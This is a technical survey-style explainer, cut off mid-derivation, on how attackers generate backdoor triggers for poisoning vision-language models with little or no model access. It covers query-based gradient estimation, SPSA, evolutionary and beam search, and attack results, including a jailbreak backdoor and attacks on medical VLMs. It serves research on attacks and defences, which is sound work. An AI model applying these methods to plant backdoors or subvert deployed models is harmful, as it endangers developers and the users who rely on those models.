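# Black-box trigger generation for poisoning vision-language models

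## Triggers, poisoned data and what "black-box" means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and either writes text in reply or scores how well an image and a text match. Developers train these models on large collections of examples, many of which come from the open web or from datasets that other people publish. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding or altering training examples so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern in the image, a string of text, or both.

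A coloured square in the corner of a photograph may work as a trigger, but researchers have also built methods to search for triggers that a model learns more reliably or from fewer poisoned examples. The search is easiest for an attacker who has a full copy of the victim model, the model that will later be trained on the poisoned data. Black-box trigger generation is the search without such a copy. The difficulty depends on what the attacker has instead, and researchers use "black-box" for several quite different situations.

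### How the models work

A generative VLM, which writes text, has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a large language model. The image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text. The connector converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the user's question. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual connector as little more than a linear layer that maps the image's embeddings into the space of the language model's word embeddings. Some designs are more elaborate, such as Flamingo, an early generative VLM with extra attention layers through which the language model receives information from the image as it writes.

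The answer comes out one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image $I$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models, gives the probability of the whole answer as

$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I).$$

Each token in the model's answer depends on the picture, the prompt and the tokens before it, so an attacker can try to steer the answer through the picture or the prompt.

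The other kind of VLM only scores how well an image and a text match. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together while pushing mismatched ones apart. To compare an image with a text, CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training. The user writes a short text for each class and picks the class whose text scores highest. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the scores as $\ell(x) = \rho\, U z(x)$, where $z(x)$ is the image's embedding, the rows of $U$ are the embeddings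 of the class texts, and $\rho$ is a scaling factor learned in training.

CLIP also matters to generative VLMs, because many of them use its image encoder as their first part.

Generative VLMs usually go through two rounds of training. Pre-training uses huge numbers of image-text pairs. Instruction tuning then uses triplets of an image, an instruction and a good response, and adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. Because instruction tuning needs far less data, and developers often get that data from third parties, most poisoning work on generative VLMs targets this second round.

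During instruction tuning, the image encoder is often frozen, meaning its weights do not change. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as typical, and *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) says it is done to preserve what the encoder learned in pre-training. In OpenFlamingo, the model *VL-Trojan* attacks, the language model is frozen too, and training changes only the parts that connect it to the encoder.

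Freezing the encoder makes the attack harder in one way, because the encoder cannot learn to respond to a trigger. If it produces nearly the same embedding for a photograph with and without a patch, the poisoned examples train the rest of the model to give different answers to nearly identical inputs. Liang and colleagues attribute the weak results of ordinary patches on OpenFlamingo to this conflict.

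Freezing also helps the attacker in another way. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MTAttack* that developers build public encoders such as CLIP into their models without further tuning, even when the rest of the model is proprietary. An attacker who knows which encoder a developer used can therefore download an exact copy of that part of the victim model. However, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that a defender can detect any direct change to a public component by comparing its checksum with that of the official release.

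### Patches and bananas

Suppose a developer is tuning a VLM to describe photographs, and an attacker adds a hundred or so photographs to the training set. They show dogs, kitchens and streets, but each has the same small patch pasted into it and the caption "banana". After training, the model describes ordinary photographs correctly but answers "banana" to any photograph with the patch. The patch is the trigger, the learned link between patch and answer is the backdoor, and adding the doctored photographs is the data poisoning. Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which one of the target responses was a sentence about a photo of a banana.

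Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. Xu and colleagues alter training images so that the model misdescribes ordinary, unmodified pictures of some subject, for instance presenting junk food as healthy. Backdoors also don't always come from poisoned data. In *FreqDoor* (2026), the attacker trains the compromised model and then distributes it. This attacker can rewrite the training objective, whereas someone who only contributes data cannot change how the developer trains the model.

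The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker must get the patch into the training set and later into a picture given to the model in use. Some triggers, however, don't require the attacker to control the later input. Zhong and colleagues use a mismatch between question and picture as the trigger, such as a question about something red when the photograph shows a white curtain. A confused user could activate this backdoor by accident.

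The weakness of the banana photographs is that anyone who looks at them will see that the captions are wrong. Researchers call such poison "dirty-label". In a "clean-label" attack, the text matches what a person sees in the picture, and the attacker makes small changes to the image. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the strictest version of the clean-label rule, which requires the attacker to leave every caption unchanged.

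### Adversarial images need no poisoning

An adversarial image also makes a model give a wrong answer, and surveys often discuss it alongside backdoors, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker takes a finished model and looks for a small change to one picture that throws it off. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* states the search for a CLIP-style classifier as

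$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(\ell(x'), y\big).$$

The attacker looks for the picture $x'$, within a permitted distance of the original $x$, that has the largest classification error $\mathcal{L}$ for the true class $y$. The attacker only has to find a weakness that the model already has.

A backdoor trigger can be an arbitrary patch because the model learns to respond to it during the poisoned training. Before that training, the banana patch has no particular effect on the model. An adversarial change, by contrast, usually has to be computed.

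Backdoor attacks and adversarial attacks overlap. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that disturbs a model's output on most pictures. Guo and colleagues use one as their trigger, reasoning that a pattern with a strong effect on embeddings is easier for a model to learn. Zhong and colleagues mention AnyDoor as a "test-time backdoor", but it adds its perturbation only when the model is in use, so by the definitions here it is an adversarial attack. The distinction matters to a defender because removing poisoned examples from a training set does nothing against a perturbation that works on a clean model. A simple check is to run the triggered pictures through the same model trained without the poison. Any attack success that remains did not come from the backdoor.

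*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an attacker who makes adversarial images using public CLIP encoders and then feeds them to other VLMs. Success in this attack shows that perturbations can carry over from one model to another, but not whether a trigger would survive the victim's training.

### What a gradient gives the attacker

Attackers who search for a pattern begin by defining a loss, a number that measures how far the model's current behaviour is from the behaviour they want. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the gradient of the loss is a list of the same length. Each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the corresponding number were raised slightly.

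With the model's weights in hand, the attacker gets the whole list from one backward pass through the network, at a cost comparable to running the model a few times. The attacker then shifts every pixel a little in the useful direction and repeats. Guo and colleagues write the update for their perturbation $\delta$ as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big),$$

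where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ trims the result so that the pattern stays faint. (The sign is positive because their $\mathcal{L}$ grows as image and caption drift apart, which is what they want.)

An attacker without the model's weights can estimate a gradient crudely by changing one number in the image at a time and querying the model to see how the loss changes. For a 224-by-224 color image, one gradient takes about 150,000 queries. Xu and colleagues took 2,000 gradient steps for each poison image, at an average of 86 seconds per image. Estimating that many gradients by the crude method would take about 300 million queries. Practical query methods need far fewer, but the gap explains why attackers want gradients so badly.

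Text is hard to optimize even for an attacker with full access. Letters can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so the attacker can use a gradient only to choose which replacements to try.

### Six kinds of access

Attacks are usually classed as white-box, gray-box or black-box, according to how much the attacker knows about the system. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge but may be able to send queries, and gray-box covers everything in between. Black-box therefore includes both an attacker who can query a model a million times and one who has never had access to it.

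Other sources define black-box differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, define it as query-only access and count an attacker who sees logits, the model's raw scores, as gray-box. NIST considers attacks that use those scores a standard type of black-box attack. *Chain of Attack* (2024) instead applies "black-box" to attacks that work on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker holds, and never query the victim model. It says that query-based attacks can sometimes count as grey-box because the attacker extracts information from the victim.

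The table sorts the cases by what the attacker actually has.

| Access | What the attacker can do with it | What the sources call it |
|---|---|---|
| All of the victim's weights | Compute gradients through the whole model | *FreqDoor*: "white-box" |
| The image encoder's weights only | Compute gradients of the embeddings, but not of the final text | Xu and colleagues: "grey-box"; Wang and colleagues: "gray-box"; Liang and colleagues: "limited access" |
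| Queries that return embeddings or scores | Measure how much each change helps, and estimate gradients from that | NIST: "black-box" (scores); Liang and colleagues: "black-box" (embeddings); Li and colleagues: "gray-box" (logits) |
| Queries that return text only | See what the model answers, with no measure of how close it came to answering otherwise | Li and colleagues: "black-box"; *Chain of Attack*: sometimes "grey-box" |
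| A surrogate only | Compute gradients on the stand-in and rely on transfer | Xu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, *Chain of Attack*: "black-box" |
| No model at all | Pick a trigger by hand and place the data | Zhong and colleagues: "black-box" |

"Black-box" appears in four of the six rows. The last row needs a qualification because Zhong and colleagues use other models to prepare their data. A language model writes question templates, and a VLM confirms that the object in the altered question is missing from the picture. But they don't use any model to search for the trigger, and they don't use the victim model at all. Strictly model-free attacks are those with a hand-picked pattern, like the banana patch.

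The rows have no fixed order from strong to weak. A surrogate gives an attacker gradients from a different model, while queries give access to the victim model but no gradients. Which is more useful depends on transfer, the degree to which a trigger made on one model works on another, and transfer can fail badly. When Liang and colleagues used an image trigger alone, it succeeded on 99.94% of test pictures if made on the victim's own encoder, but on 1.10% if made on a different CLIP encoder.

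A single attack can also fit two rows. Liang and colleagues find their text trigger by querying a text encoder and looking only at its outputs, which is a black-box search in the strict sense. In their black-box experiments, however, the encoder they query is a surrogate. The method needs no gradients, but these experiments do not show that it works against a hidden model that the attacker can reach only through an interface.

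*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) shows the same confusion in a summary of the field. It defines a black-box attacker as one who can interact with the target only through queries. Yet it lists the attack of Xu and colleagues under all three labels, although in their "black-box" experiments Xu and colleagues made the poison on two other open models and never queried the victim. Of the 65 works it characterises in detail, it classes 36 as black-box, but this count is a poor measure of how many attackers queried any model. The terms "query-only access", "surrogate" and "no model" are clumsier, but they distinguish the cases.

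### Measuring a backdoor

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In the banana example, if a tester pastes the patch into 1,000 new photographs and the model answers "banana" on 930 of them, the ASR is 93%. When the model answers in free-form text, the evaluator has to define success. Liang and colleagues count only wrong answers that contain the target word, so answering "banana" for a photograph that shows a banana doesn't count.

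A high ASR means little without the rate at which the model gives the same output when the trigger is absent. That rate should be near zero for "banana", but it may be higher for other targets. One of the targets in *BackdoorVLM* is a jailbreak, in which the model complies with harmful requests it should refuse. Before any poisoning, LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, complied with 35.6% of the test requests with no trigger. After poisoning with one simple patch, it complied with 32.3% of requests with the patch and 26.1% without it. The patch added only about six points, so the 32.3% alone would overstate the backdoor's effect.

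Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does its ordinary job on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants to preserve it because people are more likely to inspect a model that has become visibly worse. For captions, the usual score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5 scored 106.1 before tuning and around 126 after tuning on poisoned data. The rise comes from the tuning rather than the poison, because tuning changes the format and style of a model's answers and CIDEr is sensitive to both. A better baseline is a model given the same tuning without the poison. Liang and colleagues make this comparison and report nearly identical scores, 87.17 for the clean model and 87.19 for the poisoned one.

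The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Some researchers report this rate and others report the number of poisoned examples, which can give a very different impression. The same 116 poisoned examples made up 0.5% of one dataset that Liang and colleagues used and 0.16% of another. Xu and colleagues stress that as few as 50 poisoned examples can be enough, but their clean training set had only 3,500 examples, so adding 50 made the poisoning rate about 1.4%. In a training set of a million, 50 would be 0.005%.

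## How to search for a pattern using only a model's outputs

Zeroth-order optimisation uses a function's values instead of its gradients. Changing an image one pixel value at a time wastes queries, so these methods usually change all the values at once. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the image and checks whether the loss rises or falls. A single check reveals very little about the gradient, but averaging over many checks can approximate it.

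### Estimating a gradient from random nudges

Suppose an attacker wants to adjust an image $x$ made of $d$ numbers, and can compute a loss $h(x)$ from whatever the model returns. One gradient estimate goes like this:

1. Query the model with $x$ and compute the loss.
2. Draw a random direction $u$, which is a list of $d$ numbers scaled to length 1.
3. Add a small multiple of it, $\mu u$, to the image. Query the model again and compute the new loss.
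4. Subtract the old loss from the new one and divide by $\mu$. The result is the slope of the loss along $u$.
5. Multiply $u$ by this slope and by $d$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $q$ random directions and average the results.

The attacker then moves the image slightly against the estimated gradient, treating the estimate as the real gradient, and repeats the process from the new image.

A trigger has to work on many pictures, so the attacker usually averages over a batch of them as well. In that case $x$ is the pattern, and $h(x;\xi_j)$ is the loss when the pattern is on picture $\xi_j$. For $b$ pictures, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, write the estimate as

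$$\hat\nabla h(x) = \frac{1}{bq}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d\,\big[h(x+\mu u_i;\xi_j)-h(x;\xi_j)\big]}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

This costs $b(q+1)$ queries, so 10 pictures and 20 directions take 210.

The factor $d$ corrects the estimate's scale. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient, so slope times direction gives, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

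A case with two variables shows how the averaging works. Let the true gradient be $(4, 0)$. Along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ the slope is 2.4, so the estimate is $2 \times 2.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84)$, which points well away from the true gradient. Along $(0.8, -0.6)$ the slope is 3.2 and the estimate is $(5.12, -3.84)$. The average of the two estimates is $(4, 0)$. The errors cancel exactly here only because the two directions are at right angles. Random directions usually aren't, so an attacker needs to average more of them to get close.

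The size of the nudge, $\mu$, is a compromise between accuracy and resistance to noise. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point takes the mean value of the points within a distance $\mu$. A smaller nudge therefore brings the estimate closer to the real gradient. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that with a very small nudge, noise in the system can exceed the difference between the two losses. For instance, if a service rounds its scores to two decimals, a tiny nudge may produce no difference.

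The *Primer* also describes an estimate that skips step 1 and multiplies $u$ by the new loss alone. It is still right on average but varies so much that people rarely use it. For example, if the loss is around 5 and the nudge changes it by 0.01, the estimate multiplies $u$ by roughly 5, though only the 0.01 change is informative.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an older version of the same idea that uses two queries per estimate. The attacker sets each entry of a list $\Delta$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, then queries the model on both sides of the current image:

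$$\hat g(x) = \frac{h(x+c\Delta)-h(x-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}.$$

Here $c$ is the size of the nudge, and $\Delta^{-1}$ means one divided by each entry, which for $+1$ and $-1$ changes nothing. (The inverse matters for other choices of $\Delta$. Entries drawn from a bell curve would not work, because those close to zero would have enormous inverses.)

*An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) illustrates SPSA with traffic lights. Engineers who adjust one signal at a time and observe the effect on traffic might need years or decades to tune a whole city. Varying all the signals together and learning from the combined effect reduces this to several months.

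Spall notes that using only two queries per estimate saves queries overall only if the search doesn't then need far more steps. He shows that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA is as accurate after a given number of steps as the one-at-a-time method, which uses $d$ times as many queries. Both are slower than a search with real gradients. In the long run, the distance from the best solution after $k$ steps shrinks as $k^{-1/3}$ with estimated gradients and as $k^{-1/2}$ with real ones. Cutting the error to a tenth would therefore take 1,000 times as many steps with estimated gradients and 100 times as many with real ones. These rates are asymptotic, though, and an attacker with a limited query budget may stop long before they apply.

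### Why the number of variables matters

Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the random-direction estimate strays from the gradient of the smoothed loss $h_\mu$. If $\eta$ is an upper limit on the gradient's length and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes from point to point, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\nabla h(x)-\nabla h_\mu(x)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\eta^2}{b} + \frac{4d\eta^2+\mu^2L^2d^2}{q}.$$

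When the nudge $\mu$ is no larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$, $\mu^2d^2$ is at most $d$, and the bound is of order $1/b + d/q$. The $1/b$ term comes from testing the pattern on only some of the pictures, and the $d/q$ term comes from trying only some of the directions. Adding pictures doesn't reduce $d/q$, because the formula uses the same $q$ directions for every picture.

To keep $d/q$ constant, an attacker has to increase the number of directions in proportion to the number of variables. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 variables. A 16-by-16 colour patch has $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$, about 196 times fewer. If the attacker wants $d/q$ to be about 10, one estimate takes 15,053 directions for the full image and 77 for the patch. Over 1,000 steps, with one picture per step, the attacker needs about 15 million queries for the full image and 78,000 for the patch.

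The attacker can also use inaccurate gradient estimates. With 100 directions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient is typically about 0.34 for the patch and 0.03 for the full image. Steps based on either estimate still point downhill on average, but for the full image nearly all of each step is perpendicular to the true gradient. The attacker therefore has to take small steps to avoid increasing the loss, and needs many more of them.

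Attackers like patches partly because they shrink the search. Another way to do this is to spread the pattern over the whole picture but make it smooth. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) does so with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine grain. The attacker searches only over the strengths of the broadest waves, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into pixels. For a $224 \times 224$ image, keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves $28 \times 28$ strengths per colour, or 2,352 in all, which is 64 times fewer variables than the full image has.

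A search space that is too small may contain no good pattern. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this with an attack that had full access to an image classifier's gradients, so that the difficulty of searching would not distort the result. With 2,352 variables, the attack still succeeded on every image, although the mean squared change to the picture was about 2.5 times as large as in the full space. With 588 variables it succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on only 56.0%.

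In the query-only experiments, the number of queries fell by much less than a factor of 64. One attack, which uses only the classifier's final decision, needed a median of about 1,000 queries, a quarter of what it had needed before. Another, which estimates gradients from class scores, needed half as many queries as before, with a median of about 12,000 to force a chosen wrong answer. The bound of order $d/q$ applies to the accuracy of a gradient estimate, but an attacker only needs a pattern that works. Full-image attacks on these classifiers already took only 10,000 to 100,000 queries in total, fewer than it would take to estimate a single gradient one coordinate at a time.

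The frequencies a search can use matter as well as the number of variables. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, varied which frequencies an attack could use and found an improvement only when it kept the low ones. Restricting an attack to high frequencies also reduces the number of variables, but it brought no improvement. Their attacks used gradients or transfer rather than queries, so the result shows which patterns disturb a model, not how fast a search finds them. They also found that people could see low-frequency patterns at the strength tested, a maximum change of 16 out of 255 per pixel value. Restricting a search to low frequencies could therefore make it easier but produce a more noticeable trigger, which is a drawback if people may inspect the poisoned dataset.

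The same problem with dimension appears when the variables describe text. *ZIP* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tuned prompts for CLIP by optimising the embeddings of 1, 8 or 64 artificial words placed before the class name. Going from 1 word to a moderate number such as 8 improved the result with real gradients, but with zeroth-order estimates every increase made training slower and the result worse. Extra variables let the prompt express more, but a query-only search can't make use of that added capacity.

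To fix this, they described all eight words with 417 variables and shrank any gradient estimate longer than $\sqrt{417}$, or about 20. Shrinking helps because a noisy estimator occasionally produces a huge estimate, and one huge step in the wrong direction can undo many good ones. They chose this threshold because the typical spread of a zeroth-order estimate grows with the square root of the number of variables.

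### Searches that never estimate a gradient

In evolutionary search, the attacker starts with a population of random candidates and queries the model with each. The attacker then drops the worst, makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering the rest, and repeats the process for many generations. Evolutionary search can handle choices that have no gradient, such as where on the picture to put a patch. LADDER, a backdoor attack, finds its image trigger this way. According to the *Primer*, traditional derivative-free methods, including evolutionary ones, often scale badly to large problems and lack an analysis of how fast they converge. Evolutionary search also overlaps with gradient estimation. The score-based attack that Guo, Frank and Weinberger sped up uses "natural evolution strategies", a technique that averages random nudges much as the six steps above do.

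Simulated annealing keeps one candidate at a time. The attacker makes a random change and always accepts it if the loss falls. If the loss rises by $r$, the attacker still accepts it with probability $e^{-r/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and gradually drops. For a rise of 0.1, the probability is 37% at a temperature of 0.1 but under 1% at 0.02. The search can therefore move away from a mediocre solution early on, but rarely accepts a worse candidate later. The method is simple to run, but each rejected candidate uses a query without helping the attacker choose the next one.

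Bayesian optimisation makes much fuller use of past queries. The attacker fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the losses measured so far. This model predicts the loss for any untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The attacker then queries a candidate that looks either promising or informative, and refits the model. This can work very well when each query takes a lot of time or money and there are only a handful of variables. However, fitting an accurate model and choosing the next candidate both take a lot of computation, and Liu, Lu and colleagues note that the approach usually fails to scale beyond low-dimensional problems. Their own zeroth-order method was faster and more accurate than a Bayesian one on a toy problem and in a poisoning experiment. An attacker could still use Bayesian optimisation for a few settings of a trigger, such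 as its size, position and opacity, but it is unlikely to work for individual pixels.

Beam search suits text because it builds a string one character at a time. The attacker tries every first character, keeps the few that score best, tries every second character after each of those, and so on. With 26 letters and the best five strings kept at each stage, a ten-letter string takes $26 + 9 \times 130 = 1{,}196$ queries. Trying every ten-letter string would take about 141 trillion. But the search discards any string that starts badly, even if a later letter would have made it the best. Liang and colleagues find the text trigger in *VL-Trojan* with a beam search over characters.

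### What the model has to return

These methods all turn the model's output into a number, and how informative that number is depends on the kind of output. If the model returns embeddings, the attacker can compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and a target. If it returns scores, the attacker can use the probability of the target answer. Small changes to the image produce small changes in either number.

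Small changes to an image usually don't change the text a VLM produces. A model that describes a photograph as "a dog on a beach" will most likely produce the same words after a slight change to the pixels. The difference between the two losses is then zero, and so is the gradient estimate.

| Method | With embeddings or scores | With text only |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions and SPSA | Work directly | Need nudges large enough to change the answer, and a way to turn answers into numbers |
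| Evolutionary search | Works directly; a ranking of candidates is enough | Works if some candidates produce answers closer to the target than others |
| Simulated annealing | Works directly | Wanders at random while the answer stays the same |
| Bayesian optimisation | Works directly, for few variables | Needs answers turned into numbers; large flat regions give its model little to learn from |
| Beam search over characters | Works directly | Has to choose blindly between strings that produce the same answer |

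Attackers have two ways around the problem with text. One is to run each answer through a separate text encoder and measure how close its meaning is to the target sentence. By this measure, "a cat on a beach" is closer to "a photo of a cat" than "a dog on a beach" is. The similarity score still changes in jumps, but it changes more often.

The other method is to search along the border between two answers. Guo, Frank and Weinberger describe one such method for image classifiers, called the boundary attack. The attacker starts with an image of pure noise that the model already misclassifies. At each step, the attacker adds random noise, moves the image slightly towards the original photograph and queries the model. If the answer is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and draws new noise. The image gradually comes to look like the photograph, but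 the model still misclassifies it. The attack needs only the model's final answer, so it works even when a service hides its scores. Guo, Frank and Weinberger consider attacks of this type generally harder to carry out than those that use scores.

### Results on vision-language models

Query-only searches have worked on several unpoisoned VLMs. However, *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) notes that query-based attacks on these models typically alternate between altering the image and altering the text, and that the number of queries this takes severely limits their practical use.

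One of the most carefully measured examples is a benign one, *BlackVIP*, in which Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to new classification tasks without changing its weights, using only the logits it returned. They trained a small network to draw a faint overlay on each picture so that CLIP classifies it more accurately. The network sits on top of a frozen, publicly available image encoder, which leaves only about 9,000 variables to optimise. They estimated the gradient with SPSA, averaging five estimates at each step, and added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and evens out some of the noise. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, momentum raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.1%.

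Across 14 datasets, with 16 labelled examples per class, average accuracy rose from 57.6% for unmodified CLIP to 64.0%. Oh and colleagues also tested an older type of overlay, a fixed frame of about 69,000 variables around the edge of the picture. When they optimised this frame with CLIP's real gradients, accuracy reached 71.1%, but with query-based estimates it reached only 58.8%. Using estimates therefore eliminated about 12 of the 13.5 points that the frame gained with real gradients. The small network recovered a good part of this loss. Its smaller number of variables may not be the only reason, because it can also tailor the overlay to each picture.

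Oh and colleagues calculate that 10,000 queries, which would cost $12 at one commercial vision service's prices, can roughly double the unmodified model's performance. That can only apply to tasks on which CLIP starts out very weak, such as counting objects, where accuracy rose from 14.5% to 36.8%. The average gain was 6.4 points.

BlackVIP's accuracy also seems to depend heavily on the query budget. When Park and colleagues gave every method 5,000 queries and tested on 13 datasets, BlackVIP averaged 56.6%, slightly below the 57.3% of a handwritten prompt. On EuroSAT it scored 44.4%, compared with 73.1% in the original BlackVIP paper. An evolutionary method with about 4,000 variables averaged 55.6%, while Park and colleagues' own method, with 417 variables, averaged 63.4%. They started it from prompts already tuned on other tasks, so the smaller number of variables isn't the only reason for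 its higher score. Their method also adjusts the embeddings of the prompt's words, which can't be sent through an ordinary interface that accepts only text.

Attackers have used similar searches to make VLMs fail. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (ICML 2026) tested the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, a medical VLM, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about medical images, including X-rays, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. The attacker could see the scores for the next token, which showed how strongly the model favoured each option. A zeroth-order search over low-frequency patterns changed the answer in more than 40% of the cases that the model had initially got right.

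Changing a right answer to a wrong one is much easier than producing a sentence of the attacker's choice, and a restricted set of options makes it easier still. Even so, the study shows that hiding a clinical model's weights gives limited protection if the interface exposes its scores, and it recommends that operators monitor those scores. It also found that the attack worked less well when it could alter only an image's brightness. This restriction leaves fewer variables to search, which should help, but the lost freedom evidently mattered more here.

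Liu, Chen and Hu, in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, took on the harder case in which the attacker sees only text. They wanted a patch that makes a VLM produce a particular sentence, and allowed themselves 10,000 queries. The patch starts out as a picture of an ordinary object, such as a dog, and the search adds a perturbation $\delta$ to it. At each step they add $K$ faint random patterns $v_1, \dots, v_K$ to the patch, one at a time, and collect the model's answers. A text encoder measures how close each answer is to the target sentence. The pattern gets a mark $\varphi_k = +1$ if the similarity is above a threshold and $-1$ if it is below. The update is

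$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta + \frac{\sum_{k}\varphi_k v_k}{\big\|\sum_{k}\varphi_k v_k\big\|}.$$

The patch moves towards the patterns that helped and away from those that didn't.

The patches were tested on four open models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. With "I don't know" as the target sentence, between 84.5% and 90.1% of the answers matched it exactly, depending on the model and the dataset. In 100 photographs of printed patches in real places, exact matches fell to between 69.9% and 75.7% across two target sentences. The search had included random changes of lighting, angle and scale to prepare the patches for these conditions.

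These figures are very high for a search that uses only text outputs, and two details make them hard to interpret. If all $K$ answers fall on the same side of the threshold, they all get the same mark, and the update is a random direction unrelated to the model. A search that starts from a normal description of a photograph, far from "I don't know", should spend a long time in that situation, and the update rule alone does not explain how it gets out.

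On LLaVA-1.5, exact matches rose from 80.7% for a 32-by-32 patch to 87.5% for a 128-by-128 patch, then levelled off at 86.9% for 256 by 256. This is surprising because larger patches have more variables to search. The largest has 64 times as many as the smallest, and even the 128-by-128 patch has 49,152, nearly five times the number of queries allowed, so the search can't have measured the gradient with any precision. Larger patches cover more of the picture and so have more influence on the answer, which may have outweighed the harder search.

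The query-only patches also beat two attacks that use the model's gradients. On LLaVA-1.5 with MS-COCO photographs, the query-only patch produced exact matches 87.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for AnyDoor and 74.6% for CroPA. The difference must come from the design of the attacks or the test conditions, not from an advantage of queries over gradients, because an attacker with gradients can also send queries.

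## Why poisoning is harder to optimise than a single input

In the query-only attacks on VLMs described so far, the attacker queries the same model that the finished pattern has to fool. Someone who poisons training data can't do this, because the target model doesn't exist until the developer has trained it on the poisoned data. The attacker may be able to query the current version, but that version hasn't been trained on the trigger.

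Such queries reveal little about which patch a model will learn most readily, because the model responds to good and bad patches in much the same way before it is trained on the poisoned data.

### Two nested problems

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of training-data poisoning, treats the search for a backdoor trigger as a bilevel optimisation problem, which is one optimisation problem with another inside it. Let $\delta$ be the trigger, $x \oplus \delta$ a picture with the trigger added, and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants. If $D$ is the clean training set and $P(\delta)$ the set of poisoned examples, a simple version of the problem is

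$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(x \oplus \delta,\, y^*;\, \theta^*(\delta))\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, D \cup P(\delta)} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta).$$

The lower level, on the right, is the developer's training. It finds the weights $\theta$ with the smallest loss on all the examples, clean and poisoned. The upper level, on the left, is the attacker's choice of a trigger that makes the trained model give the target answer on new pictures.

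The trigger enters this problem twice, through the test picture and through the training data. A small change to it therefore has two effects on the attacker's loss:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta} + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The direct effect, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\delta$, is how the loss changes when the attacker changes the trigger on the test image and the model stays the same. The attacker can estimate it with queries. The rest of the effect is indirect, because changing the trigger also changes the poisoned training examples and therefore the weights the model learns. The attacker can observe this part only in a newly trained model.

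A toy model makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model has one weight $v$ for the trigger and outputs $v\delta$ when the trigger has strength $\delta$, where an output of 1 means the target answer. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they have no bearing on $v$. If a share $p$ of the examples is poisoned, training minimises

$$p\,(v\delta - 1)^2 + \lambda v^2,$$

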